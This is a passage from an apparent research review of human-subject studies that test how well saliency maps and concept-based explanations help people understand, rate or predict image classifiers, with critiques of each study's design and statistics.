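A description is good if other people can use it to pick the right image, whatever its wording, so nobody has to decide whether two names agree. "Animal" would be a poor description of the snow leopards whenever the distractor was also an animal. To keep people from learning a group through repeated tasks, the researchers allowed each participant only one description task per group per day.

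Descriptions were usually slightly less effective than examples, but for SeLa's least pure groups, accuracy was 84.2% with a human-written description and 71.8% with the ten examples. Some of these groups consisted of blurry or grainy photographs. People who see ten such photographs look for a shared object, but with the description "low quality photo" they know the common feature immediately. A group with low learnability can therefore still have a common feature.

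The researchers also produced descriptions automatically. A captioning program wrote a sentence for every photograph, and a second program picked one of the sentences to represent the group:

$$D_c = \underset{s \in S_c}{\arg\min}\left(\bar{d}(s, S_c) - \bar{d}(s, S \setminus S_c)\right)$$

$S_c$ contains the captions from the group, $S \setminus S_c$ contains those from all other groups, and $\bar{d}$ is the average distance in meaning. The chosen caption is close in meaning to the others in its group and far from those in other groups. The second term makes captions like "an organism" less likely to be chosen, because they are true of the group but also of many others.

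Averaged over all the purity ranges for both systems, people chose correctly 94.6% of the time with human descriptions and 93.6% with automatic ones. For MoCo's least pure groups, people did better with the automatic descriptions (83.7% versus 78.3%), though with only ten groups this could be luck.

The task may have been too easy to reveal a difference. Judging by the scores, most of the distractors were probably random, and "people playing volleyball" rules out nearly any random photograph. Another test by Laina and colleagues was much harder. They entered each description into an image search engine, took ten of the results, and checked whether SeLa put them in the group the description came from. Its first choice among the 3,000 groups was right for 18.4% of the images found with human descriptions, but only 12.6% of those found with automatic ones. The human descriptions were apparently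 more specific, which hardly mattered when participants had only two images to choose from.

### Matching a highlighted concept

For saliency maps, the distractors can be other concepts from the same class, so that recognising a dog, for example, does not help participants choose between its ear and its muzzle. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) used this design in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. Participants saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and had to match it to one of five candidates from the same class, each illustrated by highlighted examples. They also described every candidate in one or two words. Each participant answered five practice questions and 15 real ones.

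The study compared three ways of finding concepts in a network's last layer. Each approximates a table of activity, $V$, as a product $SP$. The rows of $P$ describe the concepts, and $S$ records how strongly each one appears at each place in each photograph. In non-negative factorisation, the numbers in $S$ and $P$ can't be negative, so concepts can only add to each other. The other two methods were principal component analysis, which allows negative values, and clustering, which assigns each place to a single concept and stood in for ACE.

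Principal component analysis reproduced the original network's outputs best, with non-negative factorisation close behind and clustering last. But Zhang and colleagues concluded from their experiment with people that the concepts found by non-negative factorisation were the most interpretable.

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, used the same kind of matching test with 58 participants and five ImageNet classes. They compared their method, ConEx, with ACE and MCD. Each participant answered 15 questions and could select up to three of the five candidates, or none, in each. Participants also marked which candidates they found recognisable and described those in one or two words.

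| | ConEx | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 72.1% | 58.5% | 34.3% |
| Concepts marked as recognisable | 70.5% | 49.5% | 62.3% |
| Similarity of descriptions, same concept | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Similarity of descriptions, different concepts | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

Participants said they recognised more of MCD's concepts than ACE's, but they correctly matched far fewer of MCD's. This is why researchers shouldn't rely on people's own sense of understanding.

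The last two rows account for both synonyms and vague words. The scores are cosine similarities between embeddings of the descriptions. If everyone wrote "bird" for every concept, both rows would read 1, so the gap between them matters more than the first figure alone. The gap is 0.24 for ConEx but only 0.07 for ACE and 0.08 for MCD, so for those two methods, descriptions of the same concept were barely more alike than descriptions of different concepts from the same class. The scores exclude every concept that a participant found unrecognisable, which probably inflates ACE's scores the most.

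The matching scores are harder to interpret. The paper doesn't explain how answers with several selections were scored. If an answer with three selections counted as correct whenever it included the right candidate, someone who always picked three at random would score 60%, more than ACE did. The distractors also came from each method's own concepts. If ACE produced three kinds of ocean surface for a class, a participant might easily pick the wrong one, while ConEx's candidates might be as distinct as a beak and a foot. Redundant concepts are a flaw in an explanation, but they lower the matching score even when each concept is clear by itself.

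ConEx also had an advantage, because its concepts begin as words. A language model, GPT-4o, lists visual attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears" for a golden retriever. An image segmentation program then looks for these attributes in photographs, and ConEx drops those that the program rarely finds or that cover too little of the object. The classifier helps determine which of the remaining concepts are most influential, but it can't add one that the language model didn't list. If a classifier relied on a texture that has no name, ConEx would have to explain its decisions with other concepts, and people might still find the explanation very clear.

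### Guessing which object a map is for

With vision-language models, a user can type a word and get a saliency map for it. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling Hallucinations* that these maps often highlight an object in the image even when the word refers to something absent. For instance, a map for "cat" may highlight a dog in an image with no cat.

They trace this to the way such models represent words. Let $\theta_{AB}$ be the angle between the embeddings of two words, $A$ and $B$. If a map depends linearly on the embedding, which many methods do at least approximately, then

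$$V_B = \cos(\theta_{AB})\,V_A + V_{B \perp A}$$

where $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the maps for the two words and $V_{B \perp A}$ comes from the part of $B$'s embedding that $A$ doesn't share. Across all pairs of ImageNet class names, the average cosine was 0.59. For a typical pair, the map for the absent object thus contains more than half of the map for the object that is there. The proposed remedy, orthogonal semantic projection, removes the shared part before computing the map.

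To test it, Bilgiç and colleagues recruited 200 people and used 50 photographs that each contained at least two objects. For every photograph they made maps for two objects that were present and one that was absent, using five saliency methods, each with and without the projection, which gave 1,500 maps in all. Each participant saw 30 of these and a very easy one as an attention check, which 98% passed. Participants said which of the two visible objects the map was for, or chose "None of them". Because both objects were in the picture, they couldn't answer just by working out what the scene showed.

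The projection made people significantly more accurate. The paper shows accuracy only in a chart, but its test statistics imply that the projection accounted for about 7% of the variation in accuracy that the other factors didn't explain. The corresponding figure for the choice of saliency method was about 15%, so the choice of method mattered more than the projection.

The experiment probably overstates the benefit in ordinary use. The projection removes the meaning of a given list of words, and in this study the list contained only the two visible objects and the absent one. It therefore targeted exactly the confusions that could lead participants to a wrong answer. Longer, more general lists improved results on automatic tests, but the researchers didn't repeat the human study with those lists.

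Participants could also be marked wrong for reading a faithful map correctly. If a horse in the picture raises a model's score for "sheep", a map that highlights the horse is accurate. Bilgiç and colleagues checked faithfulness separately by adding and removing the highlighted pixels and measuring the original model's response. The projection made no difference to faithfulness for one of the four methods they tested and improved it slightly for the other three. It doesn't seem to make maps less faithful, but the large gain in human accuracy isn't evidence that it makes them much more faithful.

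### Recognising an object from the visible part

Other studies hide everything outside the highlighted region and ask people what the object is. Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) did this in *MorphoSHAP* to evaluate their method, which divides a picture into nested light and dark shapes and estimates how much each one contributes to the class score. The method also gives the shapes labels based on size and geometry, such as "small circle".

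Forty-three people took part (42 according to another passage), and the researchers used 150 photographs from 150 ImageNet classes. For each photograph, participants saw a heatmap beside a masked version of it and chose one of four classes or "Not sure". They then saw the original photograph, its correct label and the heatmaps from all four methods, and picked the one or two that gave the best explanation.

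| Method | Correct class | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| PartitionSHAP | 81.6% | not given |

Grad-CAM's lead over MorphoSHAP is well within the margin of error, which is about 5 percentage points for a difference between two methods. People still preferred MorphoSHAP about four times as often, but not because its maps made objects easier to identify. Prabhakaran and colleagues also say that MorphoSHAP put the least mental load on participants because it had the shortest median decision time, 6.78 seconds, but the differences in time between the methods were not statistically significant.

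Recognising the whole object is a weak test of whether the highlighted part has a clear meaning. If a mask leaves the front half of a police van visible, people will choose "police van" without knowing whether the classifier used the lettering, the lights or the windscreen. A faithful map can also fail the test. For the wolf classifier, it would leave only snow visible, so people couldn't recognise the wolf. The study also did not test the geometric labels, MorphoSHAP's most distinctive feature.

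### Visible area and prior knowledge

Large highlighted regions can give a method an unfair advantage with people as well as with vision-language models. People may also guess from the surroundings, or fail because they don't know the name of the class. The studies dealt with these problems in different ways.

| Study | Size of the highlighted area | What participants already knew |
|---|---|---|
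| Ghorbani and colleagues | No matching reported; full photographs beside the patches in the naming task | Random patches came from the same class |
| Zhang and colleagues | Same cut-off for every map, so areas could differ | All candidates came from one class |
| Laina and colleagues | Not relevant, as the images were whole | Similar groups served as distractors; limits on repeated description tasks |
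| Elisha and colleagues | No matching reported | All candidates came from one class |
| Bilgiç and colleagues | No matching reported | Both visible objects were among the options |
| Prabhakaran and colleagues | Same area for every method | A broad category followed each class name |

Only Prabhakaran and colleagues matched the areas. They showed MorphoSHAP's most important shape and, for each of the other methods, enough of the top-ranked pixels to cover the same area. This is a major strength of the study, but it means that MorphoSHAP set the size for every method. If its shape covered most of the object, all four methods would make the answer obvious, which may be why they all scored above 80%. A fairer comparison would show each map at several sizes, such as 5%, 10% and 20% of the picture, to measure how much people need to see to identify the object.

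Few people know what a schipperke is, so participants saw the broad category next to the breed, as in "Schipperke (Dog)". This may have made the test too easy. If none of the other options was a dog, participants could choose correctly after seeing only a patch of fur and one ear. The researchers don't report how they chose the wrong options. Using four breeds of dog would make the test much harder, but participants would again need expert knowledge.

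Two more conditions would help with any of these designs. In one, participants would see random regions of the same size from the same object, as a baseline. In the other, they would see the photograph with the highlighted region greyed out and say what was missing. People can probably guess that a grey patch at the front of a robin's head covers a beak. If so, a correct answer in the main experiment doesn't prove that they recognised anything in the region.

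## Experiments that measure whether explanations match what people expect

A visual explanation is plausible when it highlights regions that people expect a classifier to rely on. People can agree on the name of a highlighted region and still find it a strange thing for a classifier to use. Researchers measure plausibility by asking people to rate explanation maps or choose between them, and by comparing the maps with regions that people mark themselves. Researchers mainly disagree about whether the results show anything besides plausibility.

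### Ratings and choices

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) used both ratings and a choice. They trained three versions of a network: one on ordinary images, one on images altered slightly to mislead it (adversarial training), and one with adversarial training plus a step that blurs the network's internal feature maps. For each version, they drew a simple saliency map, which shows how sensitive the class score is to each pixel.

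Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision rated the maps for 20 images without knowing which network each map came from. They scored, from 1 to 5, whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. Finally, they saw maps from all three networks side by side and chose the easiest to understand.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
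|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Network's accuracy on clothing images | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Network's accuracy on small photographs | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

The students put the least trust in maps from the most accurate networks. There was reason to distrust those networks, because they were far easier to fool. On deliberately misleading versions of the small photographs, the ordinary network was right only 4.8% of the time, compared with about 54% for the other two. But the students had no information about the networks' accuracy on either the original or the misleading images, and they commented mostly on how the maps looked. They called the ordinary network's maps "too noisy" and said that the blurred network's maps matched the object better.

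An automatic test of faithfulness, which removes the highlighted pixels and measures how much the network's accuracy falls, showed much smaller differences, with scores of 0.20, 0.23 and 0.24 for the small photographs. A noisy map may accurately represent a network that reacts to scattered pixels.

The blurred network scored only 0.06 points higher for trust than the other adversarially trained network, but more than twice as many students chose its maps. The two questions were different, but choices also exaggerate small differences. If everyone slightly preferred the same map, it would get 100% of the votes. Preference can be unrelated to clarity too. In the MorphoSHAP study, people's favourite maps didn't make objects easier to identify.

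Ratings also depend on things other than the map. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven graphics that explained a model's behaviour, with and without a text written by a language model. The text raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" by 0.35 points and trust in the prediction by 0.26 points, both on five-point scales.

The largest gain in perceived understanding, 0.53 points, was for the only saliency map of an image, a heatmap of a possibly defective circuit board. Nobody tested whether participants understood the model better. The text for the circuit board also mentioned that such heatmaps had helped inspectors find 93% of defects instead of 82%. That is a sensible reason to trust the system, but it isn't evidence that this heatmap was clear or correct.

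### Regions that people mark themselves

Researchers can also record people's expectations before showing them any map. *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations* (Mohseni, Block and Ragan, 2021) presents a benchmark of 1,100 photographs built this way. For each photograph, ten online workers circled the areas that best explained the object in it. Adding up their selections gives a graded mask, in which pixels chosen by more people count for more. For living things, people tended to choose the face. Researchers can then score new saliency methods against the masks without recruiting more participants.

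The score for a saliency map $S$ and a human mask $H$, both scaled from 0 to 1, is one minus their average difference over the $N$ pixels of the picture:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_u |S(u) - H(u)|$$

Under the formula, a map that doesn't overlap the mask can still score well above 0, although Mohseni and colleagues state that its error is 1, which would make its score 0. For example, if the map and the mask each cover a different tenth of the picture, they disagree on only a fifth of the pixels, so the score is 0.8. Anyone who reuses the benchmark should check how the published code handles small objects.

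Mohseni and colleagues compared the benchmark with ratings by asking 200 people to rate Grad-CAM maps of cats and dogs from 1 to 10. The ratings correlated at 0.43 with the scores based on human masks and at 0.27 with the scores based on the animal's exact outline. Even the human-mask scores explained only about 18% of the variation in the ratings. Each of the 100 photographs had about 20 ratings, so random noise is unlikely to explain all of the remaining variation. People apparently judge a finished map by different standards than they use when marking a picture themselves.

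One difference is that people rated the maps leniently. Nobody gave any map less than 3, even when a photograph contained several animals and the map highlighted only one. They also minded less when a map spilled into the background than when it missed part of the animal. They rated LIME's blocky maps lower than Grad-CAM's smooth ones, a difference the benchmark scores didn't explain.

The benchmark can't distinguish a background that people consider irrelevant from one that they consider informative. To correct for unsteady hands, the researchers deleted everything that the workers had marked outside the object's outline. Even if all ten workers had circled the snow behind a wolf, the mask would have included none of it.

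### Expectations depend on the picture and the task

Context is especially important for recognising places. *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* (Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in Dresden with 25 people and 60 photographs. Equal numbers of photographs showed objects (a lighthouse or windmill), indoor scenes (an office or dining room) and landscapes (a desert or wheat field). The researchers tracked participants' eyes as they categorised the photographs, and again as they deliberately looked at the most relevant areas. Participants also outlined those areas with a mouse.

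The researchers then compared the three records with Grad-CAM maps. For objects, the mouse outlines were the most similar to Grad-CAM, and the eye-tracking tasks gave similar results to each other. For indoor scenes, spontaneous gaze was the least similar. For landscapes, similarity was equally low for all three records.

A saliency method's similarity to human attention depends partly on how researchers measure that attention. People recognise a scene almost instantly, so their eyes may wander to the centre of the picture or to a face that has nothing to do with the category. If they draw outlines instead, they may mark all the sand in a desert or an arbitrary patch of it. No one patch of sand is the right one to expect, so low similarity for deserts probably doesn't mean that Grad-CAM has failed.

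When a saliency map differs from what people expect, the network may be using unsuitable areas, the saliency method may misidentify the areas the network uses, or people may be wrong about which areas they themselves need. Müller, Thoß and colleagues investigated this in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* by showing people only the most important 5% of each photograph. They chose the fragments using deliberate gaze, mouse outlines, Grad-CAM or XRAI, another saliency method. In the harder of two tests, 24 people saw a label, such as "lighthouse", then a fragment of either a lighthouse or a windmill, and decided whether the two matched. Thirty-two people who had taken one of the tests then rated from 1 to 10 how well each fragment depicted its category.

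| Basis for the fragment | Objects: errors, rating | Indoor scenes: errors, rating | Landscapes: errors, rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 4.0%, 9.4 | 6.2%, 7.0 | 12.9%, 7.2 |
| Mouse outlines | 4.2%, 9.7 | 9.0%, 6.8 | 10.4%, 7.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0%, 6.7 | 6.0%, 7.2 | 15.0%, 7.0 |
| XRAI | 7.5%, 8.6 | 16.2%, 4.5 | 19.4%, 5.7 |

Neither saliency method was better overall. Grad-CAM tended to show the base of a lighthouse instead of its more distinctive top, while XRAI often picked chair seats or dark computer screens in indoor scenes. The ratings followed the errors closely, so they were a good measure of how recognisable the fragments were. Participants had already tried to identify the fragments, which may have helped because they could remember which ones were hard.

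The researchers also gave the fragments to the network. For objects, its top five predictions included the right category for 80% of the fragments people had outlined with a mouse, compared with 50% for XRAI's fragments and 30% for Grad-CAM's. This is surprising because the two saliency methods were meant to show what the network relied on.

The network scored only 35% with the gaze fragments, although people found them about as easy as the outlines. Müller and colleagues suspect that the network had trouble with the fragments' scattered, blob-like shapes. It identified none of the indoor scenes from 5% of the picture. Its results therefore depend both on how well it handles large black areas and on whether the visible part is informative.

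### The same map in different displays

People's judgements also depend on how researchers draw the map. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, showed Grad-CAM maps to 90 people. A third saw heatmaps, a third contour lines, and a third binary masks, in which each pixel is either highlighted or not. In each of 60 trials, participants saw nine versions of one map, with different cut-offs or colour ranges, and selected all those they thought faithfully captured a given object.

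The researchers deliberately chose maps that fitted the object imperfectly. They sorted them using two ratios, where $S$ is the highlighted area and $G$ is the object:

$$\text{object covered} = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{highlight on object} = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S|}$$

A map was too large if it covered at least 75% of the object but at most 25% of the map lay on the object. It was too small if it covered at most 25% of the object and at least 75% of the map lay on the object. Suppose an object fills 10% of a picture. One map covers the whole object and much of its surroundings, 40% of the picture in total. Another covers only a quarter of the object and nothing else. A common automatic measure divides the area shared by the map and the object by the total area they cover together, and it gives both maps the same score, 0.25.

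People were more tolerant of maps that were too large. On average they accepted 3.59 of the nine versions, compared with 2.41 for maps that were too small. The instructions may have contributed, because two of the three criteria concerned covering the object or its characteristic parts and only one concerned staying within it. But people in the study by Mohseni and colleagues were similarly tolerant without those criteria. A saliency method that highlights larger areas therefore has an advantage in ratings.

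The type of display also affected how many versions people accepted. For maps that were too large, they accepted 4.24 on average with contours, 3.90 with heatmaps and 2.63 with masks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that viewers can ignore the dim outer areas of a heatmap, whereas a mask makes everything inside it look equally important. The difference between displays was small when the map fitted badly and grew as the fit improved.

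These averages partly reflect the settings, since a mask with a high cut-off shows almost nothing and few people would accept it. Still, the study is good evidence that researchers should display all the maps in a comparison the same way.

### Three rankings of the same methods

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared Grad-CAM, LIME and Guided Backpropagation using ratings, users' performance and mathematical metrics. Guided Backpropagation traces the class score back through the network and drops negative signals along the way, which produces maps that look like fine drawings of edges.

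The participants were graduates in information or communication technology, and each saw saliency maps from only one method. The researchers report a final sample of 168 in one place and 166 in others. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three photographs of one ImageNet class with their maps. They estimated what percentage of that class the classifier got right and predicted which of six further photographs it would classify correctly. At the end, they rated their satisfaction and trust on five-point scales.

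| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Trust in the classifier | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong predictions | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| First places on seven metrics | 2 | 4 | 1 |

None of the differences in the ratings were statistically significant, and the estimates are precise enough that a difference in satisfaction of more than about a third of a point is unlikely. But participants estimated the classifier's accuracy significantly better with Grad-CAM than with either of the other methods, and made significantly fewer wrong predictions with it than with LIME. Guided Backpropagation scored best on the metrics.

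Grad-CAM's advantage was small, and people did badly with all three methods. They might have done better by always answering "correct". The classifier, ResNet50, is right about 76% of the time on ImageNet, so this strategy would be wrong about 24% of the time on a representative set of photographs. Kares and colleagues don't report how many of the test photographs the classifier got right. They also had no group without maps, so the study can't show whether any of the methods helped.

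The displays also differed in how visible the photograph was. Grad-CAM's colours lay over a clearly visible photograph and LIME's highlights over a faint one, while Guided Backpropagation's edges appeared without one. Every group had the original photographs directly above the maps, but matching the two takes effort. The researchers acknowledge that these differences in display could partly explain Grad-CAM's lead.

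The metrics also conflicted with each other. Three of them measure fidelity, or faithfulness. Deletion, one of the three, blacks out the most important pixels first and tracks how fast the class score falls. Insertion, another of the three, starts with a blurred picture and restores the most important pixels first. Guided Backpropagation had the best deletion score but the worst insertion score.

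The two metrics for conciseness ranked the three methods in opposite orders, probably because Kares and colleagues interpreted one of them, sparseness, backwards. They treat low values as concise, but the software they used normally calculates a Gini index, which is higher when a few pixels have most of the importance. If the sparseness ranking were reversed, Guided Backpropagation would lead on five of the seven metrics, and the conflict with users' performance would be even clearer.

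The researchers also tested whether the metrics predicted how well people estimated the classifier's accuracy. Deletion and the share of the map inside a box around the object did so in the expected direction, each for two of the three methods. Other results were surprising. For example, with Grad-CAM and LIME, people estimated accuracy better when the maps were less stable under small changes to the picture.

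These results are weak evidence about any particular metric. Each metric had one average value per class for each method, so the comparisons rest on 12 classes. The analysis accounted for differences between participants but not between classes, so anything else that made some classes easier to judge could have produced the same pattern.

### Do people simply reward plausibility?

Critics of these designs argue that people rate a map highly when it looks sensible, whether or not it shows what the classifier used. For the wolf classifier, which relies on snow, a false map highlighting the animal's face would probably get better ratings than an accurate map highlighting the snow. Comparing maps with regions marked by people would have the same problem.

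In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues showed that the appearance of a saliency map can be badly misleading. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time starting from the output, and redrew the saliency maps at each step. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network's decisions should change.

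When the classifier's upper layers were randomised, Grad-CAM maps and simple maps of pixel sensitivity changed, but Guided Backpropagation maps barely changed and still showed a recognisable outline of the object. A person who compared such a map with the photograph could easily find it convincing. Failing this check is a serious problem for a method, although passing it doesn't prove that the method is faithful.

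These results also cast doubt on the metrics that Kares and colleagues used. Guided Backpropagation scored best on two of their three fidelity metrics, and they suggest that it may suit regulatory audits, although they call the evidence inconclusive. But its maps hardly depend on a network's upper layers, which gives auditors reason to be wary. Its deletion score may be good only because blacking out an object's edges makes it hard for almost any classifier to recognise.

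Empty explanations can also earn trust. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband and colleagues had participants use a prototype food recommendation app with real explanations, no explanations, or placebic ones, which sound like reasons but contain no information. Participants trusted the app about as much with placebic explanations as with real ones. The study had only 30 people in three groups, so it could have missed a considerable difference, and it didn't involve saliency maps. A review cited by Kares and colleagues found that explanations increased trust in only about half of the studies that compared them with random explanations or none.

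*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2020) tests most directly whether ratings predict usefulness. Participants judged the fat content of meals with help from a simulated AI system. Their trust in the system and their preferences didn't predict how well they performed. Mohseni and colleagues cite this result as a reason to be cautious about their own ratings.

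Buçinca and colleagues found that results from an artificial task, in which people predicted the system's output, didn't carry over to real decisions. Participants in the performance test used by Kares and colleagues also only predicted what a classifier would do, so Grad-CAM's lead on that test doesn't show that it would help people make better decisions of their own.

There is strong evidence that ratings can't establish faithfulness, and fairly strong evidence that they are a poor guide to usefulness. But they do measure something. In the follow-up study by Müller and colleagues, ratings matched performance well because people could judge from the fragment itself how clearly it depicted a lighthouse, whereas they can't judge from a map whether the network used the region it highlights.

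### When acceptance is the goal

Whether viewers accept a map sometimes matters in its own right. Müller and colleagues point to earlier research in which people came to distrust an accurate classifier because its maps made no sense to them. If a developer has two equally faithful maps of the same decision, it is reasonable to show users the one they find easier to understand, and ratings are a good way to identify it.

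Faithfulness to the network hardly matters for some uses of saliency maps. Zhao and colleagues, for example, suggest using them to teach online workers how to label images. A worker learning to spot a particular bird needs to see where it is and what sets it apart. A map that closely matches the bird is useful for this even if the network relied on the branch the bird was sitting on.

This defence doesn't apply to maps meant to help people judge whether they can rely on a classifier. Maps that highlighted snow rightly lowered students' trust in the wolf classifier, whereas maps that highlighted the animal's face would have been more acceptable but would have hidden the classifier's reliance on snow.

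Researchers who use acceptance as a measure could include maps from a network with randomised weights. If people rate these maps as highly as those from the trained network, the ratings reflect only how the maps look.

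## Experiments in which people use explanations to predict or check a classifier

Since ratings are a poor guide to usefulness, many researchers give people a task and measure how well they do it. Three tasks are common. In forward simulation, participants predict the classifier's output. In error detection, they see the output and decide whether it is right. In bias detection, they have to notice that the classifier relies on a shortcut, such as identifying wolves by the snow behind them.

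| Task | What counts as correct | What the control group sees |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | A guess that matches the classifier's output, even when that output is wrong | The same example pictures and outputs, without maps |
| Error detection | Accepting a right output or rejecting a wrong one | The same picture and output, without a map |
| Bias detection | Reporting a shortcut that exists, and not reporting one in a sound classifier | The same outputs, without maps |

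The control group matters because people can do well on these tasks without understanding the classifier. If the classifier is right about 90% of everyday photographs, anyone who names the object in each one will predict its output about 90% of the time. Researchers therefore tend to include many pictures that the classifier gets wrong. A map can also reveal the output, since a map that traces the outline of a horse suggests that the output was probably "horse". Some experiments avoid this by showing maps only with the practice examples.

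### Knowing which parts matter but not how much

People can name a highlighted region correctly and still fail to predict the classifier's output, because they also need to know how much weight the classifier gives the region. Suppose one classifier outputs "cat" when it detects either ears or whiskers, and another only when it detects both. For a clear photograph of a cat's face, a saliency map could highlight the ears and whiskers for both classifiers, and everyone would name them correctly. But if a hat covers the cat's ears in the next photograph, only the second classifier will miss the cat.

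Alqaraawi and colleagues asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 pictures. For every picture, participants saw 12 similar examples with the network's results. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for the examples, and half saw the network's scores, so some saw both and some saw neither. Participants earned £0.50 for each correct prediction.

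People predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly with maps and 55.1% without them. The difference is less than one picture in 14, with a 95% interval from almost zero to about 11 percentage points. The scores made no significant difference. The network reported an animal in ten of the 14 pictures, four times wrongly, so always answering "yes" would have been correct 71% of the time, more often than the people with maps were. Participants expected the network to be right about two thirds of the time, but it was right for only six of the 14 pictures.

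Participants also listed features they thought the network was sensitive to, and the maps had a much larger effect on these lists. Parts that a map can highlight, such as ears and legs, made up 84% of the features listed by people with maps and 55% of those listed by people without them. As Alqaraawi and colleagues point out, a map doesn't show how far the score would fall if a part were missing, or whether two parts have a joint effect. It also can't highlight general properties such as contrast, and it shows very little when the network has missed an object.

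Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, tried to supply the missing information about weight. They divided each photograph into 49 patches and searched for small groups of patches that were enough, on their own, to keep the classifier's confidence at 90% or more of its original level. For about 80% of ImageNet photographs, ten patches or fewer were enough. Some photographs had several such groups, like the classifier that accepts either ears or whiskers. (The paper gives an average of 1.87 non-overlapping groups, but also reports that 79% of photographs had only one, which would put the average nearer 1.2.)

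Their structured attention graph displays up to three of these groups. Below each group, it shows the patches that remain after one is removed and the classifier's new confidence. In the main experiment, 60 engineering students saw two versions of a photograph with different areas hidden and predicted which one the classifier would more confidently assign to the original class. Students given the graphs answered an average of 8.6 out of 10 questions correctly. Those given ordinary maps averaged 5.3 with Grad-CAM and 5.4 with a method called I-GOS, barely better than the 5 expected from guessing.

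The gain is very large, but the graph nearly gives students the answer. It shows the classifier's actual confidence for parts of the same photograph, and students could click on either option to highlight the matching parts of the graph. In a follow-up with 40 more students, scores fell significantly without the clicking or without the graph, although the graph alone still led to higher scores than either type of map. This is good evidence that people can use information about weight when given it. It doesn't show that they could predict the classifier's output for a new photograph, which is what Alqaraawi and colleagues tested.

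### Wolves, leaves and foxes

The wolf experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues had no comparison group. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, repeated the idea with a comparison group and added two other classification problems. They tested 1,150 people and, after excluding uncooperative participants, had about 240 for each problem, or 30 for each of eight conditions. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its output for seven new pictures. They saw maps only with the pictures they studied.

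The researchers score a saliency method by comparing people who had maps with people who didn't:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x))}{P(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x))}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's output for a new picture, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the guess of a person who studied $K$ examples with maps, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the guess of a person who studied the same examples without them. A value of 1 means that the maps made no difference. One control group saw maps that marked eye-catching areas of the picture, independent of the classifier. This tests whether any coloured map would help, for instance by making people look more carefully.

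The table gives the average accuracy over the three tests. SmoothGrad averages simple sensitivity maps over several noisy copies of a picture.

| | Wolf or husky | Two families of leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No maps | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Maps unrelated to the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Simple sensitivity maps | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
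| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM clearly helped people discover that the wolf classifier relied on the background, with a utility of 1.34. For the leaves, which few people could have told apart unaided, the simple maps and SmoothGrad gave a gain of about ten points. None of the six methods tested helped with the foxes. The classifier often confused the two fox species, and it had misclassified half of the pictures that participants saw.

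Colin and colleagues found that a standard deletion test of faithfulness didn't predict which methods were useful, and that the simplicity of the maps predicted usefulness only weakly. A better predictor was how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes. When a map highlights the ears of foxes in both classes, for example, people still don't know what about the ears distinguishes the classes.

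This explanation is convincing for the foxes, but the correlation behind it is weaker than it appears. The similarity scores vary mainly between the three problems, so they provide little more than three data points. The problems also differ in other ways. For example, the wolf classifier followed one simple rule, but the fox classifier's mistakes may not follow any rule that a person could learn from 15 examples.

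### Deciding whether the classifier is right

In practice, people usually see the classifier's answer and have to decide whether to accept it. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested this decision with 320 people on either ImageNet or a set of 120 dog breeds. Everyone saw a photograph and the classifier's label and confidence, along with a definition and three typical photographs of the predicted class. Some also saw a saliency map, and others saw the three training photographs of that class that the network treated as most similar to the one being classified. A third of the labels were right, a third were ordinary mistakes, and a third were mistakes the researchers had caused by subtly altering the photograph.

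| Shown in addition to the label and its confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the main object, ignoring the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

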